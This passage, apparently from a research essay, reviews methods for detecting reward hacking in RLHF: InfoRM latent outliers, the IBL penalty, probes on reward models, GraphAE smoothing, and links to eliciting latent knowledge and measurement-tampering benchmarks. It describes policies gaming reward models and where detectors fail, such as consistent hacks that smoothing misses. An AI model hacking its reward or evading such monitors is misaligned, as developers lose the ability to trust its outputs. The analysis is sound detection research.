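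The clearest outliers come from policies that were trained against a standard reward model and hacked its score, but Miao and colleagues found them in the latent space of a different model, InfoRM. They don't report what score InfoRM gave these responses. If it scored the chinchilla refusal low, its latent vector and its score would agree, and the result would show only that a better reward model can detect the failures of a worse one.

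Policies trained against InfoRM itself matter most for an internal conflict, because the same model supplies both the score being optimised and the latent space used to detect outliers. On helpfulness prompts, these policies showed no clear hacking. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, their quality declined somewhat late in training, and some of their responses drifted slightly away from the SFT responses in InfoRM's latent space. Reporting the scores of those responses would show whether InfoRM also rated them highly.

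In the standard reward model, outliers were more dispersed and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Miao and colleagues had reported in 2024 that outliers correlated only weakly with hacking in reward models without a bottleneck, and that their detection method was incompatible with such models. In the extended study, they conclude that the outlier behaviour is unique to InfoRM's latent space.

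The standard reward model's hidden states didn't reliably separate the hacked responses from the rest. This counts heavily against the idea that reward models in general register hacks as unusual, because the standard model is the one the policy had learned to exploit and the kind developers normally use. A likely reason for the poor separation is that hidden states also vary with topic, layout and many other things that have little to do with quality. An answer with an odd layout could then lie far from the rest without being bad, while a hack in a common layout could lie close to them.

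The negative result has limits. The 2025 comparison relies on two-dimensional projections of each latent space, which preserve local neighbourhoods but can distort larger distances. The researchers don't report Mahalanobis distances for the standard model, even though ordinary distance failed in InfoRM's latent space too. Mahalanobis distances are harder to compute for the standard model because inverting a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates requires more than 4,096 SFT responses.

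Overall distance can also miss information that a probe would find. With 4,096 coordinates, the D² of ordinary responses has a standard deviation of about 90. A hack five standard deviations out along one direction would add only 25 to D², too little to stand out from this variation, but a probe trained on that direction would detect it easily. The hidden states could therefore carry decodable information about hacking despite the negative result.

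Yu and colleagues' result is also contrary evidence, since their penalty for atypical hidden states helped a reward model that had no bottleneck. They tested it on school mathematics with a fixed answer format, where ordinary responses vary much less than in open conversation. Unusual hidden states may be informative in a standard reward model when the task is narrow enough.

### Why unusual does not imply bad

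Opposite deviations have the same squared distance. In the worked example, deviations of (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give D² = 17. If the second coordinate tracked clarity, the test would flag an exceptionally clear response and an exceptionally muddled one with the same p-value.

Being an outlier doesn't show whether a response is good or bad, so someone has to establish that separately. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) includes this step explicitly, though it uses gradients instead. The method summarises each response by its gradient, meaning the change it would make to a model's weights in training, and splits the responses into two clusters without using labels. An expert then examines samples for suspicious patterns to decide which cluster contains the hacks. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4's labels to establish that the outliers in their experiments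 were mostly bad, and MOP assumes the same of later outliers.

The distance is also not independent of the score, because InfoRM computes the score from the same vector. If the decoder were linear, a response's distance would satisfy

D ≥ |r − r̄| / d

where r̄ is the average score of the SFT responses and d is the standard deviation of their scores. A response that scored five standard deviations above the SFT average would therefore have a D of at least 5, however good it was. In a latent space with few coordinates, that alone would be enough to flag it. InfoRM's decoder is not linear, so the bound isn't exact, but reinforcement learning is meant to raise scores and can be expected to push responses outwards. To find out whether hacking adds anything to this, researchers would have to compare hacked responses with good ones that scored equally high. The normal responses in Miao and colleagues'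 plots come close to such a control, but the researchers did not match them by score.

The baseline is the SFT model's own responses, so the distance measures departure from what that model tends to write, including its faults. The SFT model answered the chinchilla question with several paragraphs of sensible information and then repeated much of it almost word for word. Severe repetition makes a response a hack by GPT-4's criteria, but answers like this one define the mean and covariance, so if the SFT model repeats itself often, repetition will look ordinary.

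Responses can improve without becoming outliers. In the 2024 experiments, a policy trained against InfoRM beat the SFT model in 57% of GPT-4's comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost in 16%. The policy produced few outliers, so its better responses mostly stayed within the region that SFT responses occupy. These were moderate improvements to the answers of a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. Nobody has reported a harder test, which would check whether an answer far better than anything in the SFT sample is an outlier.

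A hack can also be bad without being unusual. GPT-4 would probably not label a persuasive false answer from Wen and colleagues' policy as hacked under the three criteria, and the answer might lie close to honest ones in the latent space. MOP would also miss a policy that gave every user the same bland reply, as long as that reply was typical. If every response were exactly at the SFT mean, every distance would be zero, and so would MOP. Detecting such a policy would require comparing the whole distribution of its responses with the SFT distribution, because no single response would be an outlier.

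### Distance as uncertainty

Miao and colleagues give a better justification for treating the distance as a measure of how uncertain the score is. They derive it for a simplified reward model with a fixed encoder and a linear head, r = θ·h.

Training on preference pairs produces one estimate of θ, but many other heads would fit the pairs almost as well. These heads form an ellipsoid around the estimate. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the paired responses differed a lot, because the data constrain the weights there, and wide in directions where the responses hardly differed. If features are measured from the SFT mean, the lowest score that any head in the ellipsoid would give a new response is the estimated score minus √B times the response's Mahalanobis distance, where B sets the size of the ellipsoid.

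With √B = 0.5, the score of the response at (4, 0) in the worked example could be up to 1.0 too high or too low, and the score of the response at (2, 2) could be off by up to 2.1 in either direction, because the ellipsoid extends equally far on both sides of the estimate. A large distance means that the preference data barely constrain the score. Subtracting the distance from the score, as Miao and colleagues also do in training, is a cautious choice. Researchers who want an agent to explore add a similar quantity as a bonus.

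The proof depends on assumptions that don't quite match the experiments. It treats the preference data as samples from the SFT model, but the researchers fine-tuned their SFT models on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and took the preference pairs from Anthropic's datasets. It also treats the two responses in a pair as independent, although both answer the same prompt and share much of their content. The Mahalanobis distance therefore only approximates the uncertainty of the score. A more direct estimate would use the covariance of the differences between paired responses, which can be computed from the last-layer embeddings of a standard reward model without a bottleneck.

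Uncertainty of this sort fits rater-rejected hacks well. A reward model trained on pairs in which a refusal beat a harmful answer may have learned that refusals score high, with few pairs in which someone refused to discuss chinchillas. Its score for that refusal would then be an extrapolation. But the reward model doesn't calculate how far it is extrapolating. Researchers calculate it afterwards, from a covariance matrix that they have estimated and stored separately. A Mahalanobis detector is in effect a probe fitted to examples of one class, so it can show only that the information is decodable. (Flagging outputs that a model processed in an unusual way, whatever their content, is the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection.)

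### Other warning signs

Some signals come from the policy rather than the reward model. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), by some of the same researchers, measures how much the hidden state shrinks in overall size across a language model's final layer. RLHF generally increased this energy loss, and the increase was larger for hacked responses than for normal ones. The pattern appeared in policies based on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B.

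Energy loss has an advantage over distance because it has a direction. The researchers give a theoretical argument that an excessive increase tends to make a response less relevant to its context, so a high value is a specific reason for suspicion. However, energy loss is measured in the model that wrote the response, not in the reward model. It could help detect hacking even if the reward model had no internal sign of it, so it can't show that such a sign existed.

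A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), groups CSI with other detectors that use internal states and describes extreme outliers as early indicators of hacking. They may not be very early, because an outlier can appear only once the policy has started to produce unusual responses. Miao and colleagues listed delay as a limitation of their monitoring, which requires running the policy on a set of test prompts, and in one of their runs CSI stayed low until it jumped between steps 600 and 700. The evidence that these outliers are hacks comes mainly from the group that developed the method.

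The survey describes two approaches that make an internal deviation easier to interpret than a distance alone does. One trains a separate auditor network on a reward model's penultimate-layer representations. The other, CausalRM, divides the reward model's latent space into a part meant to carry human preference and a part meant to carry confounding features such as verbosity. A response that was unusual only in the second part would look more like a hack than one that was unusual in the first. That interpretation depends on how accurately the space is divided, and a policy could still exploit a feature that training had wrongly left in the preference part.

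## What happens when the internal signal is used in training

Most of the signals described so far were tested on responses they had not influenced. When a policy's reward depends on a signal read from activations, optimisation can make that signal less accurate, so a detector that works on fixed responses may stop working during training. How accurate it remains is a test of how closely it tracks quality.

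A linear probe is the simplest case. Suppose developers read a probe p from the reward model's final hidden state and add c times its reading to the score. The policy's reward becomes

w·h + b + c(p·h) = (w + cp)·h + b

which is the score of an ordinary reward model with a different head. The new head may be better than the old one, but a policy can still find responses that it overrates. HARVE's edited heads have the same form, and nobody has trained a policy against them.

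### Subtracting the distance from the score

Miao and colleagues did put their signal into the reward. Their penalty, IBL (information bottleneck latent regularisation), changes the reward for each response to

r − γD

Here r is the score, D is the response's Mahalanobis distance from the SFT model's responses in InfoRM's latent space, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers estimate the mean and covariance of the SFT responses once, before reinforcement learning starts.

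The best results came with γ = 0.1. If the SFT vectors follow a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, a typical response has a distance of about 11.3 and loses 1.13 points. A response at the p = 0.01 cutoff loses 1.30, and an extreme outlier at a distance of 30 loses 3. The outlier still gets a higher reward than a typical response if its score before the penalty is at least 1.9 points higher, so IBL discourages outliers but doesn't rule them out.

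The penalty would be zero for a response exactly at the SFT mean, compared with 1.13 points for a typical response. With so many coordinates, hardly any ordinary response lies near the mean, so the penalty could push a policy towards replies that are more average than the SFT model's own. Miao and colleagues found that IBL made replies shorter, but they did not measure whether it also made them more alike.

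The usual RLHF penalty, often called the KL penalty, discourages departures from the SFT model's word probabilities, even when the new wording is just as good. IBL allows new wording as long as the response's latent vector stays near those of the SFT responses.

### Is this pessimistic reinforcement learning?

Miao and colleagues claim that IBL is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. Here the worst case is the least favourable reward head θ among those that fit the preference data about equally well:

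max over policies of [ min over θ of the average of θ·h ]

For a single response, the minimum is the estimated score minus √B times the distance, as in the earlier discussion of uncertainty. IBL has the same form, with γ in place of √B.

The derivation extends the objective from one response to a whole policy by moving the minimum inside the average. This changes the problem, because the original objective uses one worst-case head for the entire policy, while the new one uses a separate worst-case head for each response. In the earlier two-coordinate example, half of a policy's responses could deviate from the SFT mean by (2, 2) and half by (−2, −2). Any head that lowers the scores of the first half then raises the scores of the second half by the same amount. The worst-case average therefore equals the estimated average, but IBL would still subtract 4.12γ from every response's score.

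With γ = √B, IBL is therefore at least as conservative as the standard worst case, and often more so. The proof also depends on the simplifying assumptions discussed earlier, and the researchers tuned γ by experiment instead of calculating √B. The theory is a good reason to distrust scores far from the data, but it doesn't guarantee that a penalised score is a lower bound on quality.

### What GPT-4 preferred

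The main evidence for IBL comes from GPT-4's comparisons of trained policies. The table shows how often a Llama2-7B policy trained with InfoRM and IBL won and lost against policies trained in other ways. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent trained with | Helpful prompts: won | Helpful prompts: lost | Harmless prompts: won | Harmless prompts: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8% | 10.9% | 65.8% | 6.4% |
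| Standard reward model and KL penalty | 66.3% | 9.6% | 42.8% | 16.1% |
| InfoRM | 28.2% | 24.2% | 39.2% | 16.3% |
| InfoRM and KL penalty | 57.0% | 13.0% | 30.0% | 24.2% |

On helpful prompts, the penalty contributed little. InfoRM without it beat the standard reward model by 58.5% to 13.9%, so the better reward model accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the penalty gave a margin of 4 points, which would need about 1,300 independent comparisons to be two standard errors above zero.

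The IBL penalty helped more on harmless prompts, where policies trained against InfoRM alone had drifted away from the SFT responses and declined in quality. Its margin was 22.9 points for Llama2-7B and between 15 and 26 points for the other three language models. When training used twice as many helpful prompts as harmless ones, which made hacking less likely, the margin on harmless prompts was only 8.7 points, as one would expect if IBL works mainly by preventing hacks. But the KL penalty, which uses no internal signal from the reward model, came fairly close to IBL on harmless prompts.

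The same version of GPT-4 labelled the hacked responses and chose the winners. The findings that outliers are hacks and that penalising them improves quality therefore both depend on one evaluator's judgments.

The share of outliers, MOP, also stayed low in the runs with IBL, but this is weak evidence because the policy was rewarded for reducing the distance that MOP depends on. The win rates, which are more informative, did not decline late in training as they did for policies trained against the standard reward model. The distance therefore apparently remained a useful guide to quality, as judged by GPT-4, throughout these runs. Each run made a single pass through the training prompts, and Miao and colleagues did not search for bad responses that score high and lie close to the SFT mean.

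### Recovered preferences as training labels

A signal can also influence training without a policy optimising against it. Mukherjee and Sitaram, whose probes were more accurate than the probed judges' own verdicts, used one probe to label training data for small policies. They trained these policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

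The experiment compared three policies trained on the same pool of pairs, labelled using the judge's verdicts, the lens probe or the original human labels. It measured how often each policy agreed with human labels on held-out pairs.

| Benchmark and judge | Policy size | Trained on verdicts | Trained on probe labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 7B judge | 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
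| LLMBar, 7B judge | 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge | 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, 9B judge | 1.5B | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge | 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

In the first row, the probe labels closed about 90% of the gap between the judge's verdicts and human labels. Those verdicts were only 53% accurate on that pool, so almost any informative labels would have helped. The gains on RewardBench 2 were small, and a second run of the last configuration showed none.

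Length could explain much of this, because it predicts most of the human labels on both benchmarks. A policy that learned only a preference about length from the probe labels could get close to the results in the table. Mukherjee and Sitaram controlled for surface features when they tested the probe, but report no such control for the policies. Their test of the policies also measures how they rank existing responses, which may differ from how well they write new ones.

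The probe labelled every pair before training began, so the policy could not search for responses that the probe overrates. The experiment shows that an internal signal can provide better labels than a judge's verdicts where the verdicts are poor, but it offers little evidence on whether the signal would stay accurate if a policy were optimised against it.

Developers could instead retrain the judge to improve its verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram tried this with a 24-billion-parameter judge and 3,349 human labels. The judge's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%, while a probe trained on the same labels reached 75.3% with the judge's weights unchanged. The fall came from safety comparisons, where accuracy dropped from 71.6% to 56.9%. The researchers used default settings and think tuning them might prevent the drop.

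### Abstaining on likely errors

The probe's confidence can also determine when a judge should hand a decision to a person. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this by sorting pairs by confidence and averaging accuracy over every possible share of pairs the judge might answer. On adversarial LLMBar, the average was 82.2% with the probe and 43.1% with the judge's own verdicts and confidence.

Most of that difference came from the probe's higher accuracy when it answers every pair. Its confidence added only about 6 points. Across the eight benchmarks, abstaining raised the probe's accuracy by 2 to 9 points. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the judge's confidence gave slightly better results than the probe's.

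If developers required at least 90% precision, the system could automatically decide every RewardBench 2 pair and 88% of the easy RewardBench pairs, and it would send all the hard, subjective comparisons to people. That would be useful for evaluation. But to protect a training run, the probe would have to lose confidence on hacked outputs, because a hack it confidently misjudged would never reach a person. All of these pairs came from fixed benchmarks, so the results don't show whether it would.

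### Smoothing scores across similar responses

In *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, Li, Fu and Guo (2026) use a reward model's hidden states in the policy update. Their method, GraphAE, works with algorithms that sample several responses to each prompt and compare them. One of these, GRPO, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours that response.

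GraphAE adjusts the scores before this step. It compares the final hidden states z of every two responses in the group and gives the pair a similarity

K_ij = exp(−|z_i − z_j|² / 2σ²)

where σ is the median distance within the group. It then calculates new scores

r̃ = (I + λL)⁻¹ r

where r is the list of original scores, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the amount of smoothing. L is the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the similarities. The new scores stay close to the originals but differ less between similar responses. For example, with λ = 1 and a similarity of 0.5, two responses that scored 4 and 0 would get 3 and 1 if no others were nearby.

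Qwen2.5-7B did better on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval benchmarks after training with GraphAE than after ordinary GRPO. On Arena-Hard, it won 45.7% of its comparisons with an older version of GPT-4 before reinforcement learning, 51.5% after GRPO and 57.8% with GraphAE. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.3% with GRPO to 42.9% with GraphAE, while its MT-Bench score hardly changed. The AlpacaEval gain for Llama-3-8B was smaller, from 34.9% to 37.6%.

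Li and colleagues also tested where the gain came from. Building the similarities from score differences alone did about as well as ordinary GRPO. Using the policy's hidden states instead gave part of the gain. Randomly reassigning the reward model's hidden states among the responses produced a worse policy than ordinary GRPO did. So the reward model's hidden states contained information useful for training that its scores did not.

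Another comparison moved every score in a group towards the group average. It was less informative because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which almost exactly cancels that change. The length-controlled AlpacaEval results for these runs still ranged from 34.5% to 36.4%, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. GraphAE's result is well outside that range.

The information need not be a sign of low quality. Smoothing corrects a score that is out of line with its neighbours' scores, but it can't correct an error that they share. If all eight responses in a group use the same trick and get the same inflated score, smoothing leaves their scores unchanged. A policy that has learned to use a hack consistently will tend to produce such groups. Smoothing also never changes a group's average score.

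In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a response to a request for a table of running totals from 1 to 5 wrongly put 15 in every row, and the reward model gave it 1.400. Its nearest neighbour had the correct totals and scored 1.322. GraphAE lowered the wrong answer's score to 1.361, which the researchers present as a successful correction. But the score fell only because the reward model had rated the correct answer even lower. The two hidden states also had a similarity of 0.90, so they did not clearly mark one answer as wrong. On average, GraphAE reversed the order of only 6.25% of the pairs in a group.

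The benchmark results come from language-model judges, and the experiments include no test on hacked outputs. Qwen trained with ordinary GRPO scored highest on Arena-Hard at the end of training, so there was no decline for GraphAE to prevent.

### Probes on the policy

Two results from probes on policies are less encouraging. A Stanford student project used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A probe on the policy's activations identified correct answers almost perfectly, but performance collapsed once the probe's output became part of the reward. In a small test from 2026, probes on a policy's activations detected hacks no better than simple checks of its output.

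The Countdown result transfers only partly to reward models. When a probe reads the policy, reinforcement learning changes the network being probed. A reward model's weights normally stay fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can affect the reward model's hidden states only through the text it writes. This removes one way for the signal to fail but doesn't make it safe, because ordinary reward hacking also happens through text alone, against a reward model with fixed weights. The Countdown result is therefore a warning that high accuracy before training doesn't guarantee a useful reward, not an estimate of how quickly a signal in a reward model would fail.

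The comparison with output checks applies more directly here as a standard of evidence. A policy's activations could contain information about how it produced an answer that the answer doesn't reveal. But a reward model computes its hidden states from the prompt and response, so any information in them about a hack must already be in that text, though perhaps in a form that simple checks miss. Comparing IBL with a direct penalty on the repetition and stock refusals in Miao and colleagues' experiments would show whether the latent distance adds anything during training.

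## How the case compares with eliciting latent knowledge

If a reward model's hidden states mark a hacked output as bad while its score stays high, the model has information that its score doesn't reflect. Getting a model to report such information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains the problem with a story about a diamond in a vault. The story fits some hacked outputs closely and others only loosely.

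### The vault

The vault has a camera and a lot of machinery that nobody can operate by hand. Its owners therefore train a model, called the predictor, to predict what the camera will record next from the current footage and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A search procedure then picks the actions with the best predicted judgement.

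A powerful search can find actions that put a fake in the diamond's place or tamper with the camera. The predicted footage looks fine, so people approve of it even though the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could not have predicted this footage correctly unless its computation reflected the tampering somewhere.

The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output head that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owners can train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly when people can't tell.

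Two different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a network of variables linked by probabilities, and that people do the same with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is. One reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the person's by searching the points for the diamond and reporting its location. The other, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and reports what a person would conclude from them.

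The two reporters agree whenever people are right, so they have the same loss on training data without mistakes. When tampering fools people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the training answers contain even one human mistake, the simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistake.

### The vault and the reward model

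Most parts of the story have a counterpart in reward modelling.

| In the vault | In a reward model |
|---|---|
| Proposed sequence of actions | Response to a prompt |
| Search procedure | Training the policy, or best-of-N sampling |
| People who judge the footage | Raters who compared the training responses |
| Predicted human judgement | Score |
| Predictor's internal computation | Hidden states |
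| Reporter | Probe on the hidden states |

The score corresponds to the predicted human judgement, not to the reporter's answer. Developers never train a reward model to report what it has represented. But we can still treat the score as an answer to the question "Is this response good?" and compare it with the answer each kind of reporter would give.

The tenancy answer in RewardHackBench cites an unsupported case, *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.* Suppose that a reward model learned from raters who had no legal training and liked citations, and that it scores this answer 3 and an answer without citations 2. Suppose also that a feature in its hidden states is active only on fabricated cases, and is active here. A direct translator would use the feature and rate the answer as bad, while a human simulator would rate it as good because the raters would. The reward model was trained to match the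 raters, so its score agrees with the human simulator. In a rater-approved hack like this one, the fabrication is latent knowledge in the original sense, because the model represents something the raters missed but still scores the answer as they would.

The gymnastics summary with "postponees" and the triple question mark is different because raters would reject it, so a human simulator would rate it as bad. A direct translator would too, if the hidden states represent the fault. The high score would then match neither reporter. People can see that the summary is bad by reading it, so an internal signal wouldn't reveal anything hidden from them. It would still save labour, because people can't read every response during training.

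This difference is clearer in the formal version of the problem that Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call the human simulator an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be a person. They call an agent robustly capable if it does as well as possible on its training objective under every change to its environment, and prove two results about such agents.

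1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn how they come about, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, unless the training method favours some capable agents over others.

They illustrate the second result with a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's perfectly accurate labels. The model could learn to predict whether code is correct or to predict how the engineer would label it, and only code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice would show which it had learned.

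Predicting evaluations is a reward model's stated task, so no theorem is needed to show that it becomes an evaluation simulator. The theorems apply only to robustly capable models, and a model that overrates the gymnastics summary isn't one, because it has failed to predict evaluations on unfamiliar text. Friedl and colleagues treat lacking capability and competently pursuing a wrong goal as separate problems, and hacks that raters reject look more like the first.

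### Does the reward model know more than its raters?

The argument that the vault's predictor has latent knowledge is that it has to predict footage, and tampering changes how that footage is produced. A reward model has to predict preferences instead, so if raters never notice fabricated cases, representing the fabrication does not lower the model's loss.

Such a representation would have to come from the model's earlier training on text. That training is closer to the predictor's task, but it doesn't guarantee the right knowledge either. A language model may assign a low probability to the name *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.* because the name wasn't in its training data, and it would assign an equally low probability to a real but obscure case.

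Friedl and colleagues describe two ways in which an AI system can know more than its evaluator. It may observe something the evaluator can't, or infer more from the same observations, as when a drone can interpret laser-scanner data that its operator sees but doesn't understand. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the response has only the second advantage. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a lot of legal text may well infer more from a legal answer than a rater with no legal training, but it is much less likely to infer more than an attorney. The unedited models in the HARVE study preferred the faulty response in many pairs, so their scores don't reflect many faults that people can identify. Some of those faults may be missing from the hidden states too.

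The questions also differ, because Christiano and colleagues chose facts about the world that people would find easy to understand, such as whether a diamond is in a room. The existence of a cited case is a similar fact, but a short story's charm depends on readers' tastes. A reward model can't have better information about those tastes than the readers do, except by predicting their reactions. ELK therefore fits a hidden factual error better than it fits low quality in general.

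### Why human labels bring the problem back

A probe trained to find hacks is a reporter, and its training labels usually come from people or from a language model standing in for them. Suppose that 100 legal answers include 20 with fabricated cases, and that the labellers miss 15 of the 20. Suppose also that the hidden states have one direction for "contains a fabricated case" and another for "contains a fabricated case that a layperson would notice". Training favours a probe that reads the second direction, because it matches every label, while a probe that reads the first disagrees with 15.

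Researchers might keep only the answers that the labellers were sure about and had judged correctly. If this removes the 15 mistakes, both probes fit the remaining 85 labels perfectly, so the labels no longer determine which probe training produces. This is the same choice as between the human simulator and the direct translator, with a probe as the reporter.

A linear probe can only use directions that the hidden states contain, which gives it some protection against learning to predict what people notice instead of reporting fabrication. If the model represented fabrication but not what people notice, the probe would have to report the fabrication. However, a reward model's training pushes it to represent what raters notice, so it is an unusually poor choice for training a reporter on the judgements of similar raters.

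The risk is much lower for the gymnastics summary, because a careful reader would label it correctly. Probes trained on human labels should therefore be most reliable for hacks that raters reject, which resemble ELK least. Expert labels extend this reliability to faults that experts can see, but the risk remains for any fault they miss. The impossibility theorems cover training methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour, so they don't settle what a probe can do here. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from inside the model as future work.

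Flawed feedback may also be more useful if the model is told how the feedback is flawed. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model during training how suggestible its evaluator was, then told it in deployment that the evaluator was strict. They hope this draws out the model's latent knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would want. In one small test, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly, and was partly rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers. Describing the evaluator lowered the model's average false-positive rate from 47.9% to 21.6%, but three of the nine runs stayed sycophantic.

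This test is easier than eliciting latent knowledge. The researchers calculated the reward from the true sums, and for the less suggestible evaluators used in training, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than accepting it. Training had therefore rewarded the behaviour the model needed in deployment. It would not do so for fabricated cases that no available rater can detect.

### Searching without labels

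Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to find a truth direction without labels. It starts from pairs such as "Is the Earth round? Yes" and "Is the Earth round? No". A probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't sum to 1, because exactly one of the two answers should be true. The second prevents the probe from giving both answers a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

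CCS uses no labels, so labelling mistakes can't push its probe towards a human simulator. But a human simulator can still meet the consistency condition. A person who believes that a case is real also disbelieves that it is invented, so a direction for "people would believe this" can have as low a loss as a direction for "this is true". Maiya and colleagues' label-free probes for judges are closely related to CCS and have the same weakness. Both methods also need outside information to determine which end of the direction is which.

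In his Cambridge master's dissertation, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, Macijauskas (2023) used such probes to build a new reward model meant to encourage truthful answers. He didn't look for hidden knowledge in a model trained on preferences, as the title might suggest. His reward model puts the policy's answer into a template that asks whether the text is truthful, adds "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and runs both through the question-answering model UnifiedQA-v2. A probe then turns the two hidden states into a reward.

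The label-free version did poorly. In one dataset, the task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. With the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA-v2, a faster relative of CCS had an AUC of 0.54 on this task, while a probe trained on labels had 0.94. Macijauskas found that the label-free probes generalised too poorly to give reasonable rewards, so he used probes trained on labels for reinforcement learning. He reports that the policy became more accurate on the target dataset without getting worse at general tasks.

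Even the labelled probe had a flaw that a policy might exploit. It gave rewards near 1 to correct "yes" and "no" answers and near 0 to incorrect ones, but it often gave very high rewards to answers that were neither "yes" nor "no". So a reward based on a model's internal representation of truth was unreliable outside the format of its training data, as an ordinary score can be.

Macijauskas himself thought that methods like CCS could probably extract only what people would take to be a model's beliefs. If so, CCS doesn't solve the human simulator problem.

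### Unusual reasons and unusual responses

Christiano proposed a different approach in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would start from situations in which the diamond is certainly safe and explain, in terms of the predictor's weights, why it predicts a diamond on camera, rather than train a reporter. For a new sequence of actions, they would check whether the same explanation holds. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the predicted footage is the same, but the explanation changes because the footage now depends on the thief having designed the fake to look real.

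In the formal version, f is a function that returns a single number, and the problem is to determine how much of f(x) − E[f], the difference between its value on a new input x and its average, comes from the mechanisms that explain its variation on trusted data. A reward model is already such a function, where f(x) is its score.

Suppose the average score is 0 and trusted responses score high because they are relevant and accurate. A good response might get 1.2 points for relevance and 0.8 for accuracy, a total of 2. A hacked one might lose 0.5 points for relevance and 0.3 for accuracy but gain 2.8 from a punctuation pattern that almost never affects the scores of trusted responses. Its total is also 2, but all of it comes from an abnormal source, so mechanistic anomaly detection should flag it.

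Latent outlier detection, as in InfoRM, measures how far a response's latent vector is from those of ordinary responses. It can disagree in both directions with a method that checks whether the model computed the score in an unusual way. A good answer on a rare topic may have an unusual latent vector but still earn its score through relevance and accuracy, so only the outlier detector would flag it. A hack might produce an ordinary final hidden state through unusual computation in earlier layers, and an outlier detector that uses only the final state would miss it. The Alignment Research Center similarly notes that a model can process an outlier normally and an innocuous input abnormally.

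In the diamond example, a thief probably can't steal the diamond and leave it on camera for the normal reason. This may not carry over to reward models. A reward model may normally score a legal answer highly because it looks well sourced, in which case an answer with a convincing fabricated case scores highly for the same reason, and there is no anomaly to find. The gymnastics summary is a more promising target for anomaly detection, because its score probably comes from something that rarely matters in ordinary summaries. ELK's distinction between translator and simulator therefore best describes hacks that raters approve, while mechanistic anomaly detection seems more likely to catch hacks that raters reject.

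When Christiano wrote the proposal, the researchers had no adequate definition of an explanation, and he thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. There is also a practical difficulty. Adding up contributions to the score, as in the example above, won't work in a real network, because Nadaf found that these contributions are an unreliable guide to cause.

### Tests where researchers know the truth

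To test an ELK method, researchers need cases in which they know the truth but withhold it from the method. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four sets of such cases in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). One is a Python version of the vault, made up of short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a list that contains a diamond object. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In some programs, the diamond is gone but all three checks pass because the code has replaced the functions that produce the measurements or left an equally hard rock behind.

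The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements. When the checks passed, a detector then had to distinguish real positives, where the diamond is there, from fake positives, where it isn't. The detector could use a trusted set of simple programs without tampering and a larger untrusted set with measurements but no true labels. This closely parallels rater-approved hacks, because a model that predicts passing checks in a fake positive is right about the checks.

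One method uses disagreement between measurements. When shine and hardness pass but the description doesn't, something suspicious has probably happened, so the researchers trained a probe to tell such cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also react when tampering succeeded completely. They trained another probe to separate trusted passes from untrusted ones, assuming that fake positives would look stranger than real ones. This resembles outlier detection, and it fails if good results in the untrusted set look as strange as the fake ones.

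On the diamond programs, four methods beat simple baselines, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true labels. The second dataset consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that must reach a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditor instead. A detector trained on the true labels was almost perfect on these stories. The disagreement method did best among those without such labels, but it was much less accurate. Probes fine-tuned only on the trusted stories did worse than chance on the untrusted ones, so they had learned a feature that tended to predict the opposite of the true label there. On a third dataset, about whether functions that pass their tests are really correct, the new methods did worse than the simple baselines.

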